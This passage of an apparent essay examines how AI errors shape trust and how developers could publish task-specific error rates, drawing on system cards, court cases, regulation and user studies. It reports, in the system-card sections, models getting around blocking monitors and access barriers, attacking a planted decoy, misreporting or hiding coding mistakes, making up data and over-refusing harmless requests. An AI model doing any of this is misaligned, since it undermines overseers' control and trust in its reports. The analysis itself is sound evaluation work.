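Developers may also learn too little if nobody generalizes. If five companies' models share a fault and each company treats the others' incidents as irrelevant, the public may suffer the same failure five times. Invented legal citations show how slowly a lesson can spread even among users. A New York court dealt with fake ChatGPT citations in 2023, and California's State Bar warned its members that November, yet Mostafavi said he hadn't known about the problem. In June 2026, Masnick described lawyers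 who submitted fake cases in a brief and then filed a corrected version with more of them.

One argument for industry standards is that they limit how far a company can cut costs at its competitors' expense. Winfree and McCluskey's results support minimum quality standards, and in Tsoy's model a minimum safety requirement increases investment. But Tsoy also finds that strict rules reduce profits, which could slow AI adoption or push the developer out of the market.

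Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, uses the American nuclear industry as a precedent. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, plant owners realized that one careless operator could damage them all. They set up a jointly owned insurer and an institute that inspects plants. An operator must belong to the institute to buy the insurance, and the inspections affect its premiums. Trout calls this an unusually effective case of self-regulation, but says it also depends on a government regulator that can revoke licenses.

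Trout works for a company that insures AI, and recommends insurance as part of the solution. The argument is also about rare disasters. Trout thinks markets already give companies more reason to prevent small product failures, so the nuclear precedent gives weaker support to standards for everyday chatbot mistakes.

The same history shows how a shared reputation can encourage secrecy. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging facts about both companies began to come out. Other plant owners pressed the two to settle, and they did. AI companies that expect to share the blame for a competitor's failure might likewise want to keep it quiet.

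Public incident records make failures harder to hide and help people outside the affected organization learn from them. The West Midlands case appears in the AI Incident Database's *West Midlands Police* and in the OECD's *AI Hallucination in Police Report Leads to Fan Ban and Public Apology* (2026), whose summary is AI-generated. Such records also help people trace harm to its source. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harm is spread out, delayed or hard to trace.

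A list of incidents can't by itself show how far to generalize from them. Popular products will appear on it more often because more people use them, even if they fail less often per request. Records would be more useful if they included the model version, the task and the exact request, so other developers could test their own models for the same mistake. Even that may not be enough, since Gizmodo reports that Microsoft could not reproduce the invented football match.

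### When wide distrust is a useful precaution

Distrusting every AI tool after one failure can be the best choice for someone who can't tell safe tools from unsafe ones. Suppose a social worker can choose between five tools, each of which saves an hour per report. One makes a serious error in 5 percent of reports and the other four in 0.5 percent, but the social worker doesn't know which is which. A tool picked at random makes a serious error in 1.4 percent of reports on average. If each error takes 100 hours to fix, the social worker would spend an average of 1.4 hours per report fixing errors, which is more than the hour saved. The social worker should avoid all five, even though four of them would save time overall.

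The answer changes if the social worker can identify the unsafe tool. Correcting errors from any of the other four takes an expected half an hour per report, so using one of them saves half an hour overall. Distrusting all five tools is also unnecessary if errors do little harm. If an error takes only 10 hours to correct, even a tool chosen at random saves an hour per report and loses an expected 0.14 hours to errors.

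The best defense of the Victorian order is that an error in a child protection report can do lasting harm, and the department could not have allowed safe uses of AI while stopping dangerous ones. OVIC, the regulator, found that the department knew almost nothing about how its staff used AI. Nearly 900 employees, almost 13 percent of the workforce, had visited ChatGPT's website in the second half of 2023. A review of one year's cases in the worker's unit found 100 with signs of ChatGPT use. The department had since issued guidance that OVIC considered broadly suitable, but the department couldn't tell whether anyone followed that guidance.

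The precaution also has drawbacks. People who write reports without AI make mistakes too, and a block on the department's network may not stop them from using a chatbot on their own phones. A ban can also outlast the reasons for it. The regulator ordered four reports over two years on how well the restrictions were working, but did not order tests of whether newer tools had become safe enough to allow.

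## How developers can tell users what a particular model does reliably

An organization that can't tell safe uses of AI from dangerous ones may have to block them all. Developers test their models before release, so they usually know more than users about where a model fails, and they could share that knowledge. For years, though, most users of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have seen only a one-line notice in the chat window that the assistant can make mistakes. That is true of every model and every task, so it gives users no reason to trust one answer more than another. A more useful notice would give the error rate for a specific version of a model on a specific kind of question, such as 8 percent.

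### What OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish

Developers report tests of a particular model in a system card, which Google calls a model card. The card for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long, according to the review *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test for hallucinations. OpenAI gave the model ChatGPT conversations in which users had reported factual errors by earlier models, then counted how often Astra made any error and how often it repeated the reported one. Astra did substantially better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But OpenAI warns against treating the results as everyday error rates, because it chose conversations in which models are especially likely to make factual errors. Users can learn from the card that Astra does better than Sol, but not how often to expect a false statement.

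Two other comparisons have the same limitation. When reporting on coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims four times as often as Astra. When the search tool was unavailable, Sol failed to disclose this ten times as often as Astra. A model that misreports one job in a thousand and a model that misreports one in five could each misreport a quarter as often as their predecessors, but users should treat them very differently. The card includes a chart of the rates behind the coding comparison, but OpenAI picked those tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the rates aren't typical either.

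The card gives more information about how much one model's behavior varies between similar situations. In the table, lower figures are better. The first three tests ran at the highest reasoning setting.

| What the model did wrong | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Tried to get around a second model that had blocked a command | 5% | 0% |
| Tried to get around other barriers, such as "access denied" errors | 64% | 19% |
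| Attacked a decoy planted near a very hard hacking problem | 55.4% | 0% |
| Caused an unwanted result while using workplace software | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The first two tests both examine whether a model stops when something blocks it. In the second, Astra looked for a way around the barrier in about a fifth of the runs, so someone who knew only the first result might wrongly conclude that it always stops. OpenAI cautions that an absence of failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model will respect restrictions in other settings. The notices that ordinary users see rarely include a warning about what a result does not cover.

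Some scores are also easy to mistake for accuracy. Astra scored 64.7 on HealthBench Professional, a test of how well models help clinicians, compared with 60.5 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The score is based on points that graders award for meeting a list of criteria, not on the percentage of answers that were right. OpenAI then adjusts it for length, because longer answers have more chances to earn points. Astra's answers averaged 3,185 characters, and OpenAI subtracted 1.47 points for every 500 characters above 2,000, which lowered its score from 68.2 to 64.7.

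Anthropic describes changes between versions by type of behavior. In its card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic reports that the model is markedly less prone than Sonnet 4.6 to hallucination and to sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The model also refused malicious hacking requests much more reliably, but it turned down more harmless ones too. This breakdown helps someone upgrading from Sonnet 4.6, who might otherwise assume that everything had improved. It is less useful for deciding whether to trust the model to summarize a contract, since hallucination may have become rarer in only some kinds of work.

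Google's model card for *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026) lists hallucinations as a known limitation in general terms and refers readers to the card for Gemini 3.7 Flash. On a help page about its Gemini products as a group, Google Cloud warns that models may be overconfident or misread the context in unusual situations that their training data hardly covered. The warning is sound, but someone using Gemini to write code would have to guess which situations count as unusual.

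Publishing these documents has depended largely on companies' own promises. Fortune (2025) reports that Google committed at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to disclose its models' capabilities, limitations, and appropriate and inappropriate uses. By April 9, 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro was already available to users, but Google had not published a card for it, though a spokesperson had said a week earlier that one was coming. Google's list of cards now includes the model, with a date of June 27, 2025.

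### Why a figure needs a version, a setting and a test

A model's error rate can nearly double when a user turns off web browsing. OpenAI's *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers hallucinations in GPT-5.2. According to the news story *Anthropic says Claude Opus 4.7 has a 92% honesty rate, less sycophancy* (2026), OpenAI found incorrect information in up to 5.8 percent of responses when the model could browse the web and 10.9 percent when it couldn't. A notice that gave only the lower figure would mislead anyone who had turned browsing off.

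The same story shows how readers can misunderstand an unlabeled percentage. It reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 89.5 and 91.8 percent on two honesty tests, where higher scores were better. It then describes Anthropic's hallucination rates as "around 90 percent" and calls them similar to OpenAI's 5.8 to 10.9 percent. The writer apparently mistook the success rate for the failure rate. Even a corrected comparison would be unreliable, because the companies ran different tests. A notice should therefore state what counts as an error and give the number of errors, not just a score.

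A model's error rate depends at least as much on the difficulty of the test as on the model. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* reports results on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions that are hard for language models. The August 2025 version of GPT-5 gave false answers to 49 percent of the questions, and the October version to 52 percent. Those figures are about five times the rate for GPT-5.2 without browsing, which OpenAI released only two months later. Most of the difference probably comes from SimpleQA's harder questions. Both GPT-5 versions had the same public name, so users couldn't tell from it which error rate applied.

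Test results also depend on the model's reasoning setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* explains that the company runs safety tests at the lowest settings, because most people use those, and capability tests at the highest, to find the upper limit of what a model can do. A person who reads about a high capability score may therefore be using a setting that OpenAI didn't measure for that score. More reasoning effort doesn't always improve results, either. Anthropic corrected its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 to say that Fable 5 did best at "high effort", not "max effort", on a test of running a simulated business.

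That correction was one of several that Anthropic made two days after publishing the card. According to the change log in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), some charts had also been labeled "Mythos" instead of "Fable". OpenAI had set up a health test wrongly and corrected Astra's scores 19 days after publishing its card. A company that had copied any of these figures into a chat window would have needed to correct them there too, and some users would already have acted on them.

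### Using one model's results for another

Developers also generalize from one model to another, sometimes with good reason. Anthropic tested Claude Mythos 5 for misaligned behavior, such as deceiving users, and said that Fable 5 would show a similar amount because the two are the same underlying model. The transfer ratio for this kind of behavior should therefore be close to 1.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes two products that share a model. Fable has extra safeguards that stop it from doing certain tasks in areas such as biology and cybersecurity, so a biologist could find that Fable 5.1 refuses a request that Mythos 5.1 completes. A result for the shared model is good evidence about how both write an essay, but poor evidence about whether both will help with an experiment on a virus.

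Gemini Robotics ER 2 is a model that helps robots understand their surroundings. Google DeepMind (2026) covers its known limitations by sending readers to the model card for Gemini 3.5 Flash, a general-purpose model. The two models may well share faults, but a robot can also fail in ways that a chatbot can't. Someone who wants to know when a robot is likely to misjudge the distance to a cup will probably not find the answer in a general account of a chatbot model's weaknesses.

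OpenAI's "dots", agents that run all the time, use GPT-6 Astra and have their own appendix in that model's card. A person who sees only the name "dots" has no reason to look under "Astra", so a notice for any product should name the model it uses.

### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, comes closest to requiring the kind of statement users need. Makers of high-risk systems must state in the instructions for use what accuracy to expect, how they measured it, and what known circumstances could change it. High-risk uses include screening job applicants and deciding who gets public benefits. The instructions go to the organization that uses the system, so a person whose benefits it calculates may never see them. Most everyday chatbot conversations fall outside these rules.

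The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2, 2026. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027 for uses such as these, so some high-risk systems in use in December 2026 may not come with accuracy figures. Since August 2025, the Act has also required developers of new general-purpose models to give companies that build on those models enough documentation to understand what the models can and can't do. It doesn't require developers to show error rates to people who use a chatbot.

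US consumer-protection law bans misleading claims about a product's accuracy. In 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) settled a case against Workado, which had advertised a tool for detecting AI-written text as 98 percent accurate. The FTC said that independent testing found the tool was right only 53 percent of the time on general-purpose text, and that the company had used a model trained to classify academic writing. The 98 percent figure might have been fair for student essays, but it would have badly misled someone checking a blog post.

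In 2024, Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals AI-written summaries of patients' conditions. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000. It did not admit wrongdoing, but agreed that if it advertised such a measure, it would explain what the measure meant and how it had calculated it.

Both cases were about figures that companies chose to publish. A company that only warns users about possible mistakes takes less legal risk than one that publishes an error rate and gets it wrong. Consumer-protection law may therefore make published figures more honest while giving some companies a reason to publish fewer of them.

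### General warnings

A good message should make people rely less on a model when it is wrong, without making them rely less on it when it is right. General warnings seem to do only the first well. In *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, Bo, Wan and Anderson (2025) had 400 people answer law-school logic questions or estimate quantities from pictures. Participants answered each question alone, then saw a language model's advice and answered again. Some groups saw a disclaimer with the advice, some saw highlighting where the model was uncertain, and some got advice that didn't state the answer outright. These measures made people follow wrong advice less but generally didn't make them better at deciding when to follow advice, which suggests that they also rejected some good advice. The experiment measured only reliance on that advice, so it can't show whether a disclaimer for one model makes people doubt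 others.

How much that matters depends on how often the model is right. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 answers right, and its users accept 90 percent of the right answers and 60 percent of the wrong ones. Suppose a warning then lowers both rates by 10 points.

| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Without a warning | 81 | 6 |
| With a warning | 72 | 5 |

Users reject nine more right answers for each wrong one they avoid. That is worthwhile only if accepting a wrong answer does more than nine times as much harm as rejecting a right one. A wrong answer might do that much harm if it's about a medicine dose, but probably not if it's about a dinner recipe.

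A general warning also can't correct expectations that are too high for one task and too low for another. Suppose a model gets 95 percent of translations and 60 percent of dose calculations right, and a user expects 80 percent for both. If a warning lowers both expectations by 10 points, the user becomes more accurate about doses and less accurate about translations. Only separate information about each task could make both expectations more accurate.

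A general warning also doesn't specify what kind of mistake to look for. Amir Mostafavi, the California lawyer who filed false quotations, had presumably seen ChatGPT's notice many times. A warning that the model sometimes invents court cases would have shown him what to check.

### Accuracy figures for each task

People use separate accuracy figures when they have them, but the figures don't fully stop them from generalizing. In the drone experiment by Walliser and colleagues, the figures helped students tell the drones apart, but one bad drone still lowered trust in the accurate ones. In the crop experiment by Erlei and colleagues, people could study the AI's record on each crop, but they still delegated the easy crop less because of the AI's errors on the hard one.

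Neither experiment tested a language model or included an explicit statement that a failure in one place is weak evidence about performance elsewhere. Developers could put that statement in a notice, but these results don't show how much it would help.

Users' experience with a model may also outweigh its published accuracy. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) found that a model's stated accuracy affected people's trust, but the effect depended on the accuracy they observed. Participants predicted the outcomes of speed dates with help from a statistical model, before most people had used a chatbot.

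A notice should include the number of tests because one mistake changes a user's estimate less when the record is longer. In the Beta-Binomial model from the three-task experiment, a user's imagined record held only four answers, and one mistake lowered their estimate by 15 points. If the user instead reads that the AI model got 180 of 200 similar questions right, and treats this as a real record, one more mistake lowers their estimate only from 90 to 89.6 percent (180 ÷ 201). People will probably give a company's own tests less weight than that, but the record should still reduce the effect of one bad answer.

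### Uncertainty about a single answer

An accuracy figure is an average, so users can't tell from it whether a particular answer is wrong. Expressions of uncertainty in individual answers can help. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*, tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less and got more questions right, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers, though they still followed some. Less personal phrases, such as "It's not clear, but", had a weaker effect that could have been due to chance.

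The experiment didn't test whether people would then expect less of another model. A model that expresses uncertainty might look worse than a competitor that makes just as many mistakes but sounds confident. Testing this would require showing people both models.

A model's expressed uncertainty is useful only if it matches the model's chance of being wrong. In the betting experiment by Dhuliawala and colleagues, confident mistakes on one kind of question also lowered people's bets on the other kind, so a misleading confidence display can make users rely less on unrelated answers. Companies should test how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy on each task before showing that confidence to users.

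### Examples of failures

A company could also show users a few typical mistakes. In the experiment by Anthis and colleagues, people who had seen more of a drawing tool's failed diagrams bid less for one new diagram from the same tool. This shows that examples can lower reliance, but not how far the effect spreads or whether people became better at spotting descriptions that the tool would draw badly.

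Which examples a company publishes could matter as much as how many. Strange answers from the parenting chatbot Dewey lowered expectations more than equally useless but understandable ones. A company could exploit this by publishing only mistakes that a person might have made. Vafa and colleagues' results suggest that the subject of the examples matters too, since people generalize between some subjects more than others. To avoid misleading users, a company could draw its examples at random from the failures in a test and state how many failures there were.

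### Apologies and explanations after an error

Chatbots often apologize when a user points out a mistake, and the wording could affect what people think went wrong. Ashktorab, Buccella and colleagues (2025), in *Who's Sorry Now*, compared three kinds of apology. A rote apology was a bare "I'm sorry", an empathic one focused on the harm and regret, and an explanatory one described how the mistake came about. The study's 162 participants read about Alice, an invented user, who caught a chatbot making three mistakes:

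- It suggested nursing or teaching when she asked for career advice, and she asked whether it would have said the same to a boy.
- It cited an article about mindfulness that didn't exist.
- It gave a reservation time that seemed wrong, perhaps because of a time-zone error.

For each mistake, participants chose the apology they preferred from every pair, nine pairs in all. They generally preferred explanations, but they favored empathy for the biased career advice. For the invented article, they had no clear preference, although they considered it a serious mistake.

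The experiment shows which apology people like, which may differ from the one that helps them most. After each apology, the chatbot fixed the problem and Alice was satisfied. Because participants never had to decide whether to accept another answer, the results can't show whether apologies changed how much people relied on the model when it was right or when it was wrong. Every choice was between two apologies, so the study also can't show whether any apology worked better than just correcting the mistake. The researchers didn't measure what participants expected on other tasks or from other models.

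Still, the explanations in the apologies illustrate how an apology could change the way people generalize. One explanation for the career advice was stereotypes in the chatbot's training data. Other companies train on much of the same text, so a user who accepts this explanation has some reason to expect similar bias from their models. A mix-up over time zones seems more specific to one conversation. In Chang and Rim's experiment on solar companies, people generalized more when they thought a problem was common in the industry, and chatbot users may respond to explanations in the same way. If so, a company would have a reason to prefer explanations that make a fault sound either isolated or common to the industry, whichever would harm it less.

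A developer that has investigated an error can explain it more reliably than the chatbot can. A chatbot writes its account of a mistake the same way it writes any other answer, so it may get the cause wrong. In the "seventeen" conversation, for example, ChatGPT's voice mode misidentified its own model.

Studies of how apologies affect trust and use have mixed results. Ashktorab and colleagues cite research in which people found robots more likable when they apologized, but more capable when they also offered a plan to fix the error. In *When Robots Say No*, trust recovered further after an explanation. Ammari and colleagues found that students used ChatGPT more in the week after it apologized, though the apologies may not have been the reason. If an apology brings people back without making the model more accurate, they may accept more wrong answers.

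### Who gains from stressing differences between models

Naming the model that failed can prevent a lot of unfair blame. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) identifies Claude Mythos 5 as the model that uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository during a test, so readers can see that the report is not about, say, an old version of Claude that edits their emails. OpenAI has also begun to publish more about its models' failures. *"Not solved": OpenAI discloses six new model incidents* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company disclosed six cases of models hiding mistakes or making up data, and explained how it would report such incidents in future.

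The same practice can help a company distance itself from a fault that its other models share. After the "seventeen" video, an OpenAI employee pointed out that ChatGPT's voice mode had used an older model. This was accurate and useful, but also convenient for the company, and it didn't by itself show that newer models count letters correctly. OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page now lists a card for GPT-Live-1.1, the next version of the voice model, but a higher version number isn't evidence that the fault is gone.

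People may accept claims of difference too easily. In Study 3 by Longoni and colleagues, a note saying that the states used different contractors removed most of the gap between algorithms and people. The note would probably have had the same effect even if the algorithms had shared the fault. Language models often share faults, even when different companies made them, so a notice telling users to judge each model separately could make them under-generalize.

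Companies should at least apply the same standard to good and bad results. If sharing an underlying model is a reason to assume that Fable 5 is as well behaved as Mythos 5, it is also a reason to assume that Fable 5 can fail in the same ways, unless its extra safeguards would prevent it. If a company says that a failure doesn't carry over to its newest model, it should not use the older model's good results to advertise the new one without testing again.

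Better still, companies could test the claim. Suppose a voice model miscounts the letters in 20 of 50 words, and the developer gives its main model the same words. If the main model gets only one wrong, the developer has good evidence that the fault is mostly confined to the voice model. If it gets 15 wrong, replying "that was an older model" would be misleading. An independent laboratory could test competitors' models too, since a company has an interest in choosing competitors and publishing results that make it look good.

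The other objection to detailed notices is that their figures go out of date. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page dates the cards for Gemini 3.6, 3.7 and 3.8 Flash to July 21, August 13 and September 2, 2026, about three weeks apart. OpenAI updated GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in October 2026 without changing their names. A later version can also lose some of an earlier improvement. GPT-6 Astra was much more honest about its coding work than GPT-5.6 Sol, but *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI found both GPT-6.2 models more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out known obstacles when describing their work. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) came out on November 17, 75 days after the card for GPT-6 Astra.

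An error rate measured on the previous version of a model is a better guide than none. The rough estimates from version updates put the warranted transfer ratio between one version and the next on the same task at about 0.5 to 0.7. A company could keep showing the old figure, clearly labeled (for example, "measured on the previous version"), until new results are ready. But it should withdraw the figure once its own tests show that the new version does worse.

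### A sample notice

The following notice uses only published results for GPT-6 Astra. It is short enough to appear when a user first lets the model act in their email or other workplace software.

> **GPT-6 Astra: acting for you in workplace software**
>
> OpenAI tested this model on tasks in email, messaging, web browsing, project management and sales software, and published the results on September 3, 2026. The model caused an unwanted result, such as sharing private data or making an unauthorized purchase, in 3.0 percent of tests, compared with 8.0 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI made the tests difficult on purpose, so the rate in everyday use may be lower. These figures apply when the model follows OpenAI's rules on asking for your approval. They don't cover whether the facts in an email are right or how well the model writes code, and they don't apply to GPT-6.2 Astra. Other companies'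 models may make the same mistakes, but OpenAI did not include them in this comparison.

Leaving out the approval rules changed the rates to 18.8 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 3.4 percent for Astra. A business that builds a product on GPT-5.6 Sol without the rules could therefore see more than twice as many unwanted results as the notice suggests. The overall rate also doesn't show differences between kinds of harm. With the rules, Astra's rate was 4.3 percent for unauthorized transactions and zero for destructive actions, so a notice that appears before a purchase should give the rate for unauthorized transactions.

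The sentence about other companies' models is meant to prevent under-generalization. Without it, a user who reads about Astra's mistakes might switch to a competitor's agent and stop checking its purchases. The sentence about facts in emails is meant to prevent the opposite error, where a user sees the low rate and trusts the model with a different task.

The notice should also give the number of tests, because a small test can produce a low rate by luck. If OpenAI had run 500 tests, a rate of 3.0 percent would have a margin of error of about 1.5 points either way:

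1.96 × √(0.03 × 0.97 ÷ 500) = 0.015

If a model takes no destructive actions in 300 tests, its true rate of such actions could still be as high as about 1 percent, since the upper limit of a 95 percent confidence interval is roughly 3 ÷ 300. "None in 300 tests" is therefore more accurate than "never" and nearly as short.
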